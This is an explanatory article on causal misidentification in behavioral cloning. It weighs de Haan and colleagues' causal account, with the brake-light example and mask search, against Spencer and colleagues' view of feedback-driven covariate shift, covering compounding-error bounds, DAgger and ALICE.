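# Causal misidentification in behavioral cloning: a distinct failure or a form of covariate shift

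## How a cloned policy can predict well and act badly

Behavioral cloning builds a controller for a car, a robot arm or a game character by copying an expert. The expert, usually a person but sometimes another program, performs the task while a computer records each observation (such as a camera image or joint angles) and the action the expert took. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, a function from observations to actions, to those records. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, date the practice to 1964, and Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, still describe it as a standard approach in robotics.

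De Haan and colleagues gave the name causal misidentification, also called causal confusion, to a failure in which a cloned policy relies on things that correlate with the expert's actions but don't cause them. Other researchers doubt that this failure needs its own name. They class it as covariate shift, a mismatch between training and use that imitation learning researchers knew about long before 2019. A third group holds that the problem is causal only when the expert acts on information the learner lacks.

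### Fitting the expert and replacing the expert

The demonstrations are a list of pairs (x, a), where x is an observation and a is the expert's action. Behavioral cloning usually chooses the policy π that maximizes the sum of log π(a | x) over the training pairs, so that the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. The held-out error is the policy's error in predicting the expert's actions in demonstrations kept out of training.

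Low held-out error is good evidence that a program labels photographs well, because its label for one photograph has no effect on the next. A driving policy's steering, however, determines what the camera sees a moment later, and the held-out recordings show only the views that the expert's steering produced. The policy's held-out error can therefore be low even when its deployed performance, which is how well it does when its own actions determine its later inputs, is poor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot faces observations that no demonstration contains.

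Some gap of this kind is unsurprising, but the dispute started with a stranger pattern, in which extra input lowers held-out error and makes deployed performance worse. De Haan and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary driving policies that have the same network architecture. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked.

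A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so a lit brake indicator in one frame is an excellent predictor of braking in the next. Model A learns to brake only when the light is on, and it predicts well on recorded drives. On the road, the light stays off until model A brakes, and model A does not brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. Model B's input omits the light, so it learns to brake for the pedestrian and drives well. The light is a nuisance variable, meaning that it correlates with the expert's action in the demonstrations but does not influence it.

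De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained two policies of the same architecture to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave one of them the car's past positions as well as the current view. The policy with the history had lower validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error (0.834 against 0.989). But it covered little more than half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30).

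In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that policies conditioned on previous actions often perform far worse in use than their held-out error suggests, but they dispute the explanation. Lazzati and colleagues, including Levine, a co-author of the 2019 paper, offer another rival explanation. They report that history-conditioned policies, which take in past observations as well as the current one, typically do very poorly in practice. They suspect a shortage of data, since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the history.

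### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Write p_demo for frequencies in the demonstrations and p_use for frequencies once the policy is in control, and let a stand for the right action, which the expert's choice defines. Under covariate shift the inputs change in frequency while the right action for each input stays the same:

p_use(x) ≠ p_demo(x), and p_use(a | x) = p_demo(a | x).

Under conditional shift the right action for a given input changes:

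p_use(a | x) ≠ p_demo(a | x).

Covariate shift occurs when a policy cloned from daytime driving is used mostly at dusk. If a policy cloned from French drivers is used in Britain, the problem is conditional shift, which statisticians often call concept shift, because people there drive on the other side of roads that look much alike. Covariate shift is feedback-driven when the policy's own past actions change its inputs.

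Under covariate shift, the demonstrated actions are correct but some inputs are underrepresented, so weighting those inputs more heavily or collecting more of them can repair the policy. Under conditional shift, the recorded actions are wrong for the new setting, so the learner needs new labels or information it was missing.

Reweighting the demonstrations can recover the average loss in use when only the distribution of x has changed. Let ℓ(x, a) be the loss on one pair. The average loss in use is the sum of p_use(x) · p_use(a | x) · ℓ(x, a) over all pairs. If p_use(a | x) equals p_demo(a | x), we can substitute the second for the first, then multiply and divide by p_demo(x). The sum becomes an average over the demonstrations in which each pair has weight p_use(x) / p_demo(x). *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) derives this identity for a setting close to control,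 in which a deployed model alters the inputs it later receives. Under conditional shift, p(a | x) changes, so the substitution is invalid, and no weights on x alone can make it valid in general. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore treats a later phase of learning, possibly with newly labelled examples, as unavoidable in that case.

### How small errors compound

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists covariate shift among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies on real robots. Mistakes accumulate because even a small one takes the policy to a state, or situation, that the expert seldom visited. The policy was trained on few examples of such states, so it makes more mistakes there and moves even further from the states the expert visited.

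Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get, in a theorem they credit to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let a run consist of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

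J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the learner has T chances to leave the expert's path, so the probability that it does so at least once is at most Tε. The other arises because ε no longer limits the learner's behavior after it leaves, so it may incur the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

For example, a car that makes ten decisions a second for ten seconds has T = 100. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it would make 0.1 wrong decisions on average if it met only the expert's states, but the bound allows up to 10. Over a hundred seconds, the bound allows 1,000 wrong decisions, which is as many as the car makes in total, so it no longer gives a useful limit.

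This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems that do show quadratic growth. One of them, from Kääriäinen (2006), is close in structure to the brake light. A program predicts the next item in a sequence from the previous item. In training it receives the correct previous item, and in use it receives its own last output. With error rate ε the expected number of mistakes over T steps is

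T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is about 4.7 mistakes, compared with the 0.1 expected from the training error. The formula matches a process in which one error persists until another cancels it.

The picture improves a good deal if ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a car that drifts within its lane u is small, because the expert can steer back. Where one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. (Spencer and colleagues print the T²ε theorem with the error averaged over the learner's states. In that form it is true but weaker than the uTε result, since u never exceeds T; the original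 takes the average over the expert's states.)

Ross and colleagues devised DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to obtain that better guarantee. It starts with ordinary behavioral cloning. The learner then drives, and the expert labels each state it reached with the right action. The algorithm adds these labels to the original data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process with that policy driving. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in the series has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy in hindsight over all the states collected. DAgger requires the expert to stay available during training. Spencer and colleagues object that this is often impractical, because a person must supply quick corrections for a machine that is not responding to them.

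Later papers have found both slower and faster growth in error than T². Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the error of behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss can grow only linearly in T if the expert is deterministic, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and the same parameters are used at every time step. For continuous actions such as joint torques, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that look benign. Foster and colleagues add that the usual theoretical assumptions are often too coarse to explain the instabilities seen in practice, and cite the 2019 paper on causal confusion among their examples.

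None of these bounds depends on why the learner made its first mistake. A policy that misjudges a curve and one that relies on a dashboard light can have the same ε and the same guarantee. Both camps use additional terms to discuss whether the reason matters.

### Confounders, interventions, realizability and the density ratio

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In the driving example, a pedestrian stepped into the road a second ago and is still there. The pedestrian made the driver brake then, which lit the bulb, and makes the driver brake now. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous observation and the previous action together as the confounder. An unobserved confounder is missing from the learner's inputs. How much it matters whether the confounder is unobserved is one of the main points in dispute.

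The do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. Suppose the driver brakes in 5% of all frames and in 95% of the frames that show the light on, so p(brake | light on) is 0.95. If a mechanic wires the bulb to a switch and turns it on at random moments, the driver, who never looks at the bulb, still brakes in 5% of frames, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 0.05. In a graph with arrows from causes to effects, do(x) deletes every arrow that leads into x. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) frames the question for imitation as how the expert's action would change if someone intervened and set the current state. Where p(a | do(x)) equals p(a | x), there is no confounding between x and a, and Spencer and colleagues use that equality as their test.

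An expert is realizable if its policy is in the class of policies the learner can represent. Realizability can fail because the class is too simple, such as one with only linear functions, or because the expert used information missing from the learner's inputs. Even with a realizable expert, the learner can fail on a small dataset. If the light and the braking coincide in every recorded frame, a policy that relies on the light and a policy that relies on the road fit the data equally well, and both may be in the class. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a paper on medical prediction, notes that with enough data, a correctly specified model needs no reweighting under covariate shift, while an over-constrained model can fit only some regions of the input well and benefits from weights that favor the regions that matter in use.

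The density ratio, which is the weight p_use(x) / p_demo(x) from the reweighting identity applied to states, measures how much more often the learner meets a state than the expert did. If the expert came within a meter of the curb in one frame out of 1,000 and the learner does so in one out of 10, the ratio there is 100. If the ratio never exceeds C, an error rate of ε on the expert's states can become at most Cε on the learner's. With C = 100, one error in 1,000 can become one in 10. If the learner reaches a state that the expert never visited, the ratio is infinite and there are no demonstrations to reweight. Even when the ratio is finite, reweighting is numerically unstable with few samples (*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, 2024).

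The disagreement is over two questions. The first is whether a policy that brakes for the light instead of the pedestrian is making a mistake about causes, which calls for interventions to find the right ones, or showing covariate shift, which more data, a richer policy class or reweighting could fix. The second is how often cloned policies fail in this way outside tests that researchers built to produce the failure.

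## The case for a distinct causal failure

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues described causal misidentification as a "somewhat surprising and very problematic effect of distributional shift", not as a rival to covariate shift. They use "distributional shift" to mean that the cloned policy visits different states from the expert. Their 2018 workshop version has nearly the same phrase. They claim that the shift harms the policy through particular inputs, and that a policy that ignores those inputs can withstand the shift. DAgger instead tries to reduce the shift itself, without changing the inputs.

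The 2018 version also distinguishes the failure from overfitting and from difficulty in training. An overfitted model memorizes its training data and predicts new data from the same source badly, whereas a policy that relies on the brake light predicts held-out drives well. Difficulty in training doesn't explain the failure either, because it occurs even when the policies with and without the extra input reach the same training error.

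### The graph and the definition

The state at time t is a list of variables, X = (X_1, …, X_n), such as the brake light, the car's speed and the position of a pedestrian. Some of them influence the expert's action A, and de Haan and colleagues call these the causes. The others are nuisance variables, and the learner does not know which are which. The previous state and the previous action together form Z. The causal graph has two kinds of arrow:

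- Z → X_i, for every variable in the state
- X_i → A, for the causes only

In the driving example, the confounder Z makes the light and braking correlated in recordings, although the graph has no arrow from the light to the action.

Once the policy is in control, its own action replaces the expert's in Z. The light then shows whether the policy braked, so the light by itself no longer indicates what the expert would do. The expert would still brake for a pedestrian in the road. De Haan and colleagues define causal misidentification as occurring when cloned policies "fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions". This definition requires the policy both to rely on the wrong inputs and to fail in use, so a policy that relies slightly on the light but still drives well does not qualify.

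### Proposition 1 and its proof

De Haan and colleagues treat any change in the states a policy encounters as an intervention on those states. Robustness then depends on p(A | do(X)), the distribution of the expert's action when something outside the system sets the state.

Proposition 1 concerns a learner with a causal model of its own. The model consists of a graph Ĝ of the form just described and a set of functions, each of which computes one variable from its causes and some noise. The learner must be faithful, which means that its variables show no independence beyond what the graph implies. Let G* be the expert's graph. If

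p(A | do(X)) under G* = p(A | do(X)) under Ĝ, for all X and A,

then Ĝ = G*.

The proof starts with an intervention on X, which deletes the arrows from Z into X and so removes the indirect route from the light through the past to the action. In the remaining graph, an input can affect the action only through a direct arrow, so it is independent of the action exactly when it has no such arrow.

The expert and the learner respond identically to every setting of the inputs, so an input changes the learner's action exactly when it changes the expert's. The same inputs therefore have arrows to the action in both graphs. All the other arrows are the same by assumption, so the graphs are equal.

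This argument depends on faithfulness. Without it, the learner's graph could contain an arrow from the light even if the learner's function multiplied the light by zero, so the graphs would differ while the behavior was the same.

### Whether good driving needs the right graph

De Haan and colleagues describe answering every intervention correctly as sufficient for robustness, and Proposition 1 shows that doing so requires the right graph. But a policy might be robust without matching the expert everywhere, so this doesn't establish that robustness requires the right graph. The proposition doesn't involve a reward function, a cost function or the frequency of states, so it treats states the policy never meets the same as those it meets constantly.

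A small change to the car example shows the gap. Suppose a policy always brakes for a pedestrian and brakes with probability 1/2 when the road is clear but the light is on. Its graph is wrong because it has an arrow from the light to the action, and the policy fails the condition in Proposition 1 because the expert never brakes on a clear road. After each pedestrian leaves, the policy brakes for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 extra frame on average, which is a tenth of a second at ten decisions a second.

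The right graph does not guarantee good driving either. Two policies may have the same graph because both use only the view through the windshield, yet one brakes 30 meters from a pedestrian and the other brakes at a dangerous 3 meters.

Work on prediction under interventions also supports this view. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) recall a known result that a predictor using only the target's direct causes has the lowest worst-case error if interventions can set the other variables to any value. When interventions are limited, this is not always true, and in linear models other predictors can do better. Driving imposes such limits, because the brake light comes on only when the policy brakes and so cannot take arbitrary values.

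*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent with low regret across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result, and when it is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. But the theorems assume that the agent's decision does not change the environment that determines its score, and the paper explicitly excludes Markov decision processes, the standard model of control tasks. The theorems also let the agent use a different policy for each shift, while a cloned policy stays fixed. The claim that a cloned driver needs the right causal graph to perform well therefore remains an intuition. De Haan and colleagues state their version carefully, saying that a policy must rely only on true causes to be "maximally robust".

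### Why recordings do not reveal the graph

If the right graph is useful, the easiest way to get it would be to infer it from the demonstrations. The PC algorithm, a standard method for this, tests which variables become independent once others are known. In the graph above, knowing Z blocks the indirect route between an input and the action, so an input should be a cause if it still carries information about the action once Z is known, and a nuisance variable otherwise.

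De Haan and colleagues point out that this test fails when the state is fully determined by the past. If X_i is a deterministic function of Z, it adds no information once Z is known, even if the expert looks only at X_i. The data then contain an independence that the graph does not imply, which violates faithfulness. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a minimal example. In a chain U → V → W where V is an exact function of U, the PC algorithm deletes the true arrow from V to W and also finds no arrow from U to W, so W appears to have no cause.

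The test case is MountainCar, in which a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gather speed. The expert acts on the car's position and velocity. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action as a nuisance variable, then measured mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

| Input | Information about the expert's action (bits) | The same, once the previous state and action are known |
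|---|---|---|
| Position (cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Velocity (cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In the middle column, the nuisance variable, the previous action, looks about as useful as velocity and much more useful than position. In the right-hand column, all three are close to zero. The previous action is part of Z, so its true value in that column is zero and the 0.027 must be estimation error. Position and velocity, the two causes, both score below that error, so the test would reject them along with the nuisance variable.

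Proposition 1 is compatible with this argument, even though the proposition assumes faithfulness and the argument implies that faithfulness fails. The proof requires faithfulness only after the intervention has removed the arrows from Z into X, and in the resulting graph the past no longer determines the state.

Scoring whole graphs by how well they fit the recordings worked better, but not reliably. In the 2018 version, de Haan and colleagues ranked all eight possible sets of causes for MountainCar this way. The true set came second, behind the set of all three inputs, and came first only when they added a preference for fewer causes. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 14 inputs including the planted ones, the true set ranked 743rd of 16,384.

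Deterministic parts of the state are common. The car's frame never changes in the camera image, and a robot told to reach a fixed goal sees the same goal at every step. But the argument applies only to tests that condition on the past. One could instead compare frames with the same road view but different lights, and see whether the driver's braking differs. This requires no intervention, but the recordings must contain enough such frames, and the learner must see everything the expert acts on. The second condition holds in this graph. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that the graph has no explicit unobserved confounder, and critics of the causal account start from that observation.

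### One network, many masks

De Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner has to intervene. Their method trains a policy for every possible set of causes, then looks for the best one.

A mask G is a list of n zeros and ones, with a one for each input that the policy may use. There are 2^n masks, which is 8 for MountainCar and about a billion for a game with 30 inputs, so training a separate network for each is out of the question. A single network covers them all. At each training step the program draws a mask at random, multiplies the inputs by it so that the excluded ones become zero, and gives the network both the masked inputs and the mask itself. The network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever the mask lets through:

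π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The mask goes in as a separate input so that the network can distinguish an excluded variable from one whose value happens to be zero.

The search for the right mask can use either expert queries or trial runs. With expert queries, the steps are:

1. Run policies with randomly drawn masks and record the states they reach.
2. Measure how much the masked policies disagree about each state, and keep the states with the most disagreement.
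3. Ask the expert what to do in those states.
4. Score masks by how well their policies match the expert's answers, and return the mask that comes out best.

If a state shows a pedestrian and an unlit indicator light, a policy that relies on the view of the road will brake, while one that relies on the light will not. Asking the expert what to do in that one state therefore eliminates many masks.

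Trial runs, which de Haan and colleagues call policy execution, don't require an expert. The program draws a mask, runs the corresponding policy through the task from start to finish, and records the total reward. It doesn't need rewards for individual steps.

Neither search can try a billion masks, so de Haan and colleagues assume that each input contributes separately to a mask's score. A linear regression on the masks tried so far estimates a vector of weights w, one per input. The program then draws each new mask G with probability proportional to exp(w · G), which favors inputs that have helped. The search therefore estimates n weights instead of 2^n scores. The assumption could mislead the search where two inputs are useful only together, but they consider it sensible because the search ends by choosing a single mask.

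### Results against DAgger, dropout and GAIL

The tests used MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). In each, the observation included the previous action as a planted cue, which had made ordinary clones perform worse. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes brought the policy close to the performance of a clone trained without the cue. De Haan and colleagues also checked the masks selected by the search and found that the masks kept the true causes and excluded the cue. This check matters because a search that picks policies by their reward would find a good one whether or not the reason for its success was causal.

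The mask search's expert queries closed only part of the gap on these two tasks, but it needed far fewer of them than DAgger. With the cue left in its input, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match a clone trained without the cue. In the 2018 experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the mask search used fewer than 20 queries on MountainCar and around 140 on Hopper. The difference is plausible because DAgger uses expert answers to train a new policy, while the mask search uses them only to choose among policies it already has. DAgger's eventual success also shows that enough labels in the right states cure the failure without anyone identifying the nuisance variable.

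Dropout, which hides inputs at random during training, was the closest alternative. Bansal and colleagues had used it to stop a driving policy from copying its past actions. De Haan and colleagues tested it by taking the same masked network and switching on every input after training. This policy improved on the ordinary clone on MountainCar and Hopper but did clearly worse than the mask search, and on Atari it helped only in UpNDown. So most of the benefit came from choosing a mask rather than from random masking during training.

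Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from Ho and Ermon, trains a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the learner's runs from the expert's, and adjusts the policy until the discriminator can no longer do so. On Hopper, GAIL learned equally well with and without the planted cue, and de Haan and colleagues conclude that causal confusion is not an issue for it. It needed about 1,500 episodes, compared with tens for the mask search, but performed better in the end than the expert-query version. In comments published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer gave the causal explanation that a policy relying on the wrong cause ends up in different states from the expert, which the discriminator can detect. This is reasonable, but GAIL would also be immune if covariate shift were the whole problem, because it trains on the states that the policy reaches.

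Results on Atari were mixed. GAIL never got above chance. Trial runs raised the reward in all three games and, in Pong and UpNDown, matched a clone that had the same compressed image input but no cue. Expert queries did not work. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor proxy for reward, and the 2018 version points to a reason, which is that two quite different policies may both be optimal. The failure of expert queries is a difficulty for the causal account, because querying the expert is a more direct form of the intervention in Proposition 1 than trial runs are.

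### Disentangled inputs and the cost of intervening

A mask can remove the brake light only if some input contains the light and nothing else, and camera pixels are not separated this way. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and tends to encode different features in different numbers. The lists had 30 entries for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown, and the compression alone reduced performance somewhat. In Pong, the β-VAE separated the features well enough that replacing the entries identified in the search as nuisance changed the planted digit but not the ball and paddles.

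They tested the requirement by rotating MountainCar's three inputs, so that each became a mixture of position, velocity and previous action. The rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 trial runs, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, dispute that the inputs must be disentangled. They applied the same mask-and-search method to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube from one arm to the other, masking the roughly 154,000 raw features of an ordinary image network. They trained with six distracting cubes on the table and tested without them. The standard policy completed 23% of transfers, a policy with a randomly chosen mask completed 48%, and theirs completed 82%, so a good part of the gain came from training under masks and the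 rest from the search. Their proof shows that dependence among the inputs does not prevent a learner from recovering how the action depends on its causes. It does not cover a single input that mixes a cause with a nuisance variable, which was the difficulty in the rotation test. The shift in their experiment also came from the experimenters' change to the table, not from the policy's own actions.

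Intervening also raises practical problems. In the comments that NeurIPS published, another reviewer doubted that people could say what they would do in a state shown out of context, and asked whether trial runs would be safe in the real world. Searching over masks for a driving policy means putting some policies on the road that brake only in response to the brake light. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both expert queries and rewards by intervening only on the state in which a run begins. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a true cause. The method still needs disentangled inputs, and they tested it on two simple simulated systems, a cart that balances a pole and a reaching arm.

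### What the causal account adds

Unlike the compounding-error bounds, the causal account predicts that the harmful inputs will be those that record the expert's past actions, in tasks where actions change smoothly enough for the last one to predict the next. It also predicts that removing such an input will raise held-out error but improve the driving. A general theory of covariate shift is compatible with that result but gives no reason to expect it from removing the brake light in particular.

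The repair also takes less work for the same reason. If one input is at fault, the learner has to find and exclude it but can keep the demonstrations it already has. A reviewer asked whether the lesson was just not to add past actions to the input. De Haan and colleagues reply in the final paper that real problems often have no original set of inputs to go back to. For example, nobody adds the brake light as an input, because it is already in the camera image.

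The mask search is unnecessary when the nuisance variable is known in advance. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticizes the search for relying on simplified environments with an added cue and for requiring access to the environment during training. Its own method targets one nuisance variable, the previous action, and learns only from recordings.

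## The case for feedback-driven covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues illustrate their view with a driver approaching a yellow light. In choosing between throttle and brake, she may consider the timing of the light, any pedestrians and whether she was already braking. A policy cloned from her recordings learns that the previous action predicts the next one almost all the time. Eventually it brakes by mistake on the road, the mistake becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues trace reports of such feedback to Pomerleau's 1989 work on self-driving and cite later reports involving steering, braking and speed.

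In this example, the previous action can be one of the driver's reasons for braking. A policy that gives it too much weight has the right causal graph and still gets stuck, so the definition of causal misidentification doesn't cover its failure. Removing the previous action from the input could also do harm, because smooth control often has to depend on past actions. Spencer and colleagues' explanation requires only that an input predicts the expert's action well and that the policy's actions change that input.

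### The confounder is in the data

Spencer and colleagues object that de Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as the confounder even though the learner observes both. They consider confounding absent if p(a | do(s)) equals p(a | s), and they found no true confounder in the 2019 experiments.

The two sides disagree partly because they apply the test to different inputs. The equality fails for the brake light alone, as the example of the mechanic's switch showed, but holds for the whole observation. The past affects the driver's braking only through the view of the road and the state of the light, so p(brake | road, light) equals p(brake | do(road, light)). If her braking also depends on her previous action, as at the yellow light, adding that action to the input restores the equality.

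Cloning conditions on the whole observation, so the correlation between the light and braking doesn't bias the quantity the learner is trained to estimate, and a perfect estimate would ignore the light.

### What unlimited data would fix

Cloning is consistent when every variable is observed and the demonstrations contain every relevant combination of inputs (full support). Under these conditions, the learned policy converges to the expert's as the amount of data grows without limit.

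A learner can find out that the driver responds to the road and not to the brake light if it has enough frames of two kinds: those with a pedestrian and the light off, and those with a clear road and the light on. The first kind occurs in the frame where the driver starts to brake, and the second in the frame just after the pedestrian has left. In all the frames between, a pedestrian is present and the light is on. A recording with 100 stops therefore has only about 100 frames of each kind, however long the stops last.

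Spencer and colleagues conclude that if cloning fails even though the learner sees everything the expert acts on, the learner had too little data or a policy class that cannot represent the expert. The remaining error ε "concentrates unevenly", in their words, because the learner relies on inputs that predict the expert's actions well but are affected by the learner's own earlier actions. A policy that follows the brake light makes its few errors in the frames where a stop begins or ends, and those errors determine what it sees next.

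### Three regimes

To study how errors compound, Spencer and colleagues then assume unlimited data and ask which problems remain. T, ε and u mean the same as in the earlier bounds, where ε is the error rate on the expert's states.

| Regime | Is the expert realizable? | Density ratio | Extra cost of cloning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | No condition | None, because ε can reach 0 | More data and a broad policy class |
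| Goldilocks | No | At most C | At most min(TCuε, T²ε) | A simulator and the existing demonstrations |
| Hard | No | Unbounded | Up to T²ε | An expert who answers queries during training |

The paper illustrates these regimes with a drone that learns to fly through a forest. In the Goldilocks regime, the expert's flights include some near misses, so the recordings show how to recover from them. In the hard regime, the drone reaches places where the expert never flew, and no recorded action applies. The paper speculates that the Goldilocks regime is fairly common in real applications, but it doesn't measure C in any task.

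The Goldilocks bound follows from the performance difference lemma, which compares two policies by switching from one to the other a decision at a time. Let J_t be the expected cost when the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. Then J_0 is the expert's cost and J_T is the learner's, so the extra cost is the sum of the differences J_t − J_(t−1). The two runs in each difference are the same except for who makes decision t, which they make in a state the learner has reached. Write A(s, a) for the cost that action a adds in state s if the expert acts from then on. The lemma is

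J(learner) − J(expert) = Σ_t E[A(s_t, π(s_t))],

where s_t is the learner's state at step t.

If the expert is deterministic, A is zero wherever the learner agrees with the expert and at most u elsewhere. The sum is therefore at most Tu times the rate at which they disagree on the learner's states. If the density ratio is at most C, that rate is at most Cε, so the extra cost is at most TCuε. The older bound of T²ε also holds, so the extra cost is at most the smaller of the two.

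The new bound is an improvement only when Cu is less than T. With C = 100 and u = 1, it is no better for ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second (T = 100), but ten times smaller for a hundred seconds (T = 1,000). C also depends on the learner as well as the task. A longer run may take the learner further from the expert's states, and if C grows in proportion to T, the bound is quadratic in T again.

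### Where reliance on the brake light falls

Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning came close to the expert on the standard benchmarks, and they place those benchmarks in the easy regime. The tasks with a planted cue belong there too if the network can represent an expert that ignores the cue. On this reading, a failure on those tasks shows that the learner is still far from the limit of unlimited data. The three regimes describe only that limit, so they can't be used to predict how much data a learner will need to overcome a particular cue.

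If the policy class can't represent the expert, reliance on the brake light can fall in either of the other regimes. Suppose a policy stops for a pedestrian and stays stopped after the road clears because its brake light is on. The expert was in that state for one frame after every stop, so the density ratio is large but finite. A policy that doesn't brake because the light is off reaches the pedestrian at full speed. The expert was never in that state, so the ratio is infinite. The value of u also differs between the two cases, because an expert who takes over can drive away from a needless stop but can't undo a collision.

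Two policies with the same ε can therefore have very different values of C, depending on whether their errors feed back. C is more informative than the T²ε bound, which is the same for both policies, but we can't tell from C which input is responsible.

### Reweighting with ALICE

Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) to remove the factor C without asking the expert anything further. The obstacle is circular. The right weights for the demonstrations depend on the states the policy will visit, which depend on the weights used to train it. ALICE therefore alternates between the two:

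1. Run the current policy in a simulator and record the states it reaches.
2. Estimate the density ratio at each state in the demonstrations.
3. Weight the loss on each demonstrated action by that ratio, add the result to the losses from earlier rounds, and train a new policy on the total.
4. Repeat, then return the policy that does best in validation.

If a policy stays put after a stop, the simulator produces many frames with a clear road and a lit brake indicator. In the few recorded frames like these, the driver releases the brake. Those frames get large weights, so training penalizes the next policy heavily for getting them wrong.

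One way to estimate a density ratio is to train a classifier to distinguish two sets of examples. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) does this for whole trajectories and estimates the ratio as d/(1 − d), where d is the classifier's output after training on equal numbers from each set. If the classifier gives a state a 0.9 probability of having come from the learner, the ratio is 9. Because such estimates can become unreasonably large, Spencer and colleagues often raise them to a power between 0 and 1 to bring the weights closer together.

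For the reweighting version the guarantee is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + Tu(ε + γ),

where γ is the average size of the error in the estimated ratios. (The paper prints γ without absolute values, but the proof needs them, since overestimates and underestimates would otherwise cancel.) C no longer appears, but ε now stands for the weighted loss, which for the same policy can be up to C times the ordinary one. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the class contains a policy that does well on the heavily weighted states. That is plausible when a small network has to choose where to be accurate. If the network can't detect pedestrians at all, the weights won't help.

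A second version takes its loss from FAIL, an algorithm by Sun and colleagues (2019), and trains the policy so that its next states resemble the expert's. It requires one-step recoverability instead of a bounded density ratio, meaning that from whatever distribution of states the learner is in, some policy must be able to bring the next states within ε of the expert's. This condition fails for a car that has missed its exit, and Spencer and colleagues call it "often a very strong requirement". A third version combines the two losses and has an extra cost of at most T(ε + uγ), so u has no effect if the ratio estimates are perfect.

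Their appendix shows that when recovering from a mistake takes k steps, cloning and ALICE can both reach an extra cost of order T²ε, while DAgger keeps it to order kTε. If a mistake can never be undone, every method can reach order T²ε.

### The missing test

Spencer and colleagues write in their abstract that the shift can be mitigated "both theoretically and practically". But their experiments include only ordinary clones, with and without the previous action as an input. They explain that these clones already perform well on the benchmarks, so ALICE has no room to improve on them. They report no experiment in which ALICE stops a policy from relying on a nuisance variable.

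For partially observed tasks, Spencer and colleagues cite the experiments in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. These include a version of the method without its adversary, the component that removes information about the previous action. They regard this version as plain cloning with a better network, and point out that its reward is similar to DAgger's in many of the tasks. This result supports their claim about policy classes but doesn't test reweighting.

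Later work on reweighting mostly addresses shifts that the learner's actions do not cause. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, train a policy against the worst plausible weighting of the expert's data. The shift they address arises when the recordings misrepresent the expert's own behavior, as when cameras in different rooms record at different rates, and they assume a realizable expert. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* uses weights to correct for corrupted demonstrations.

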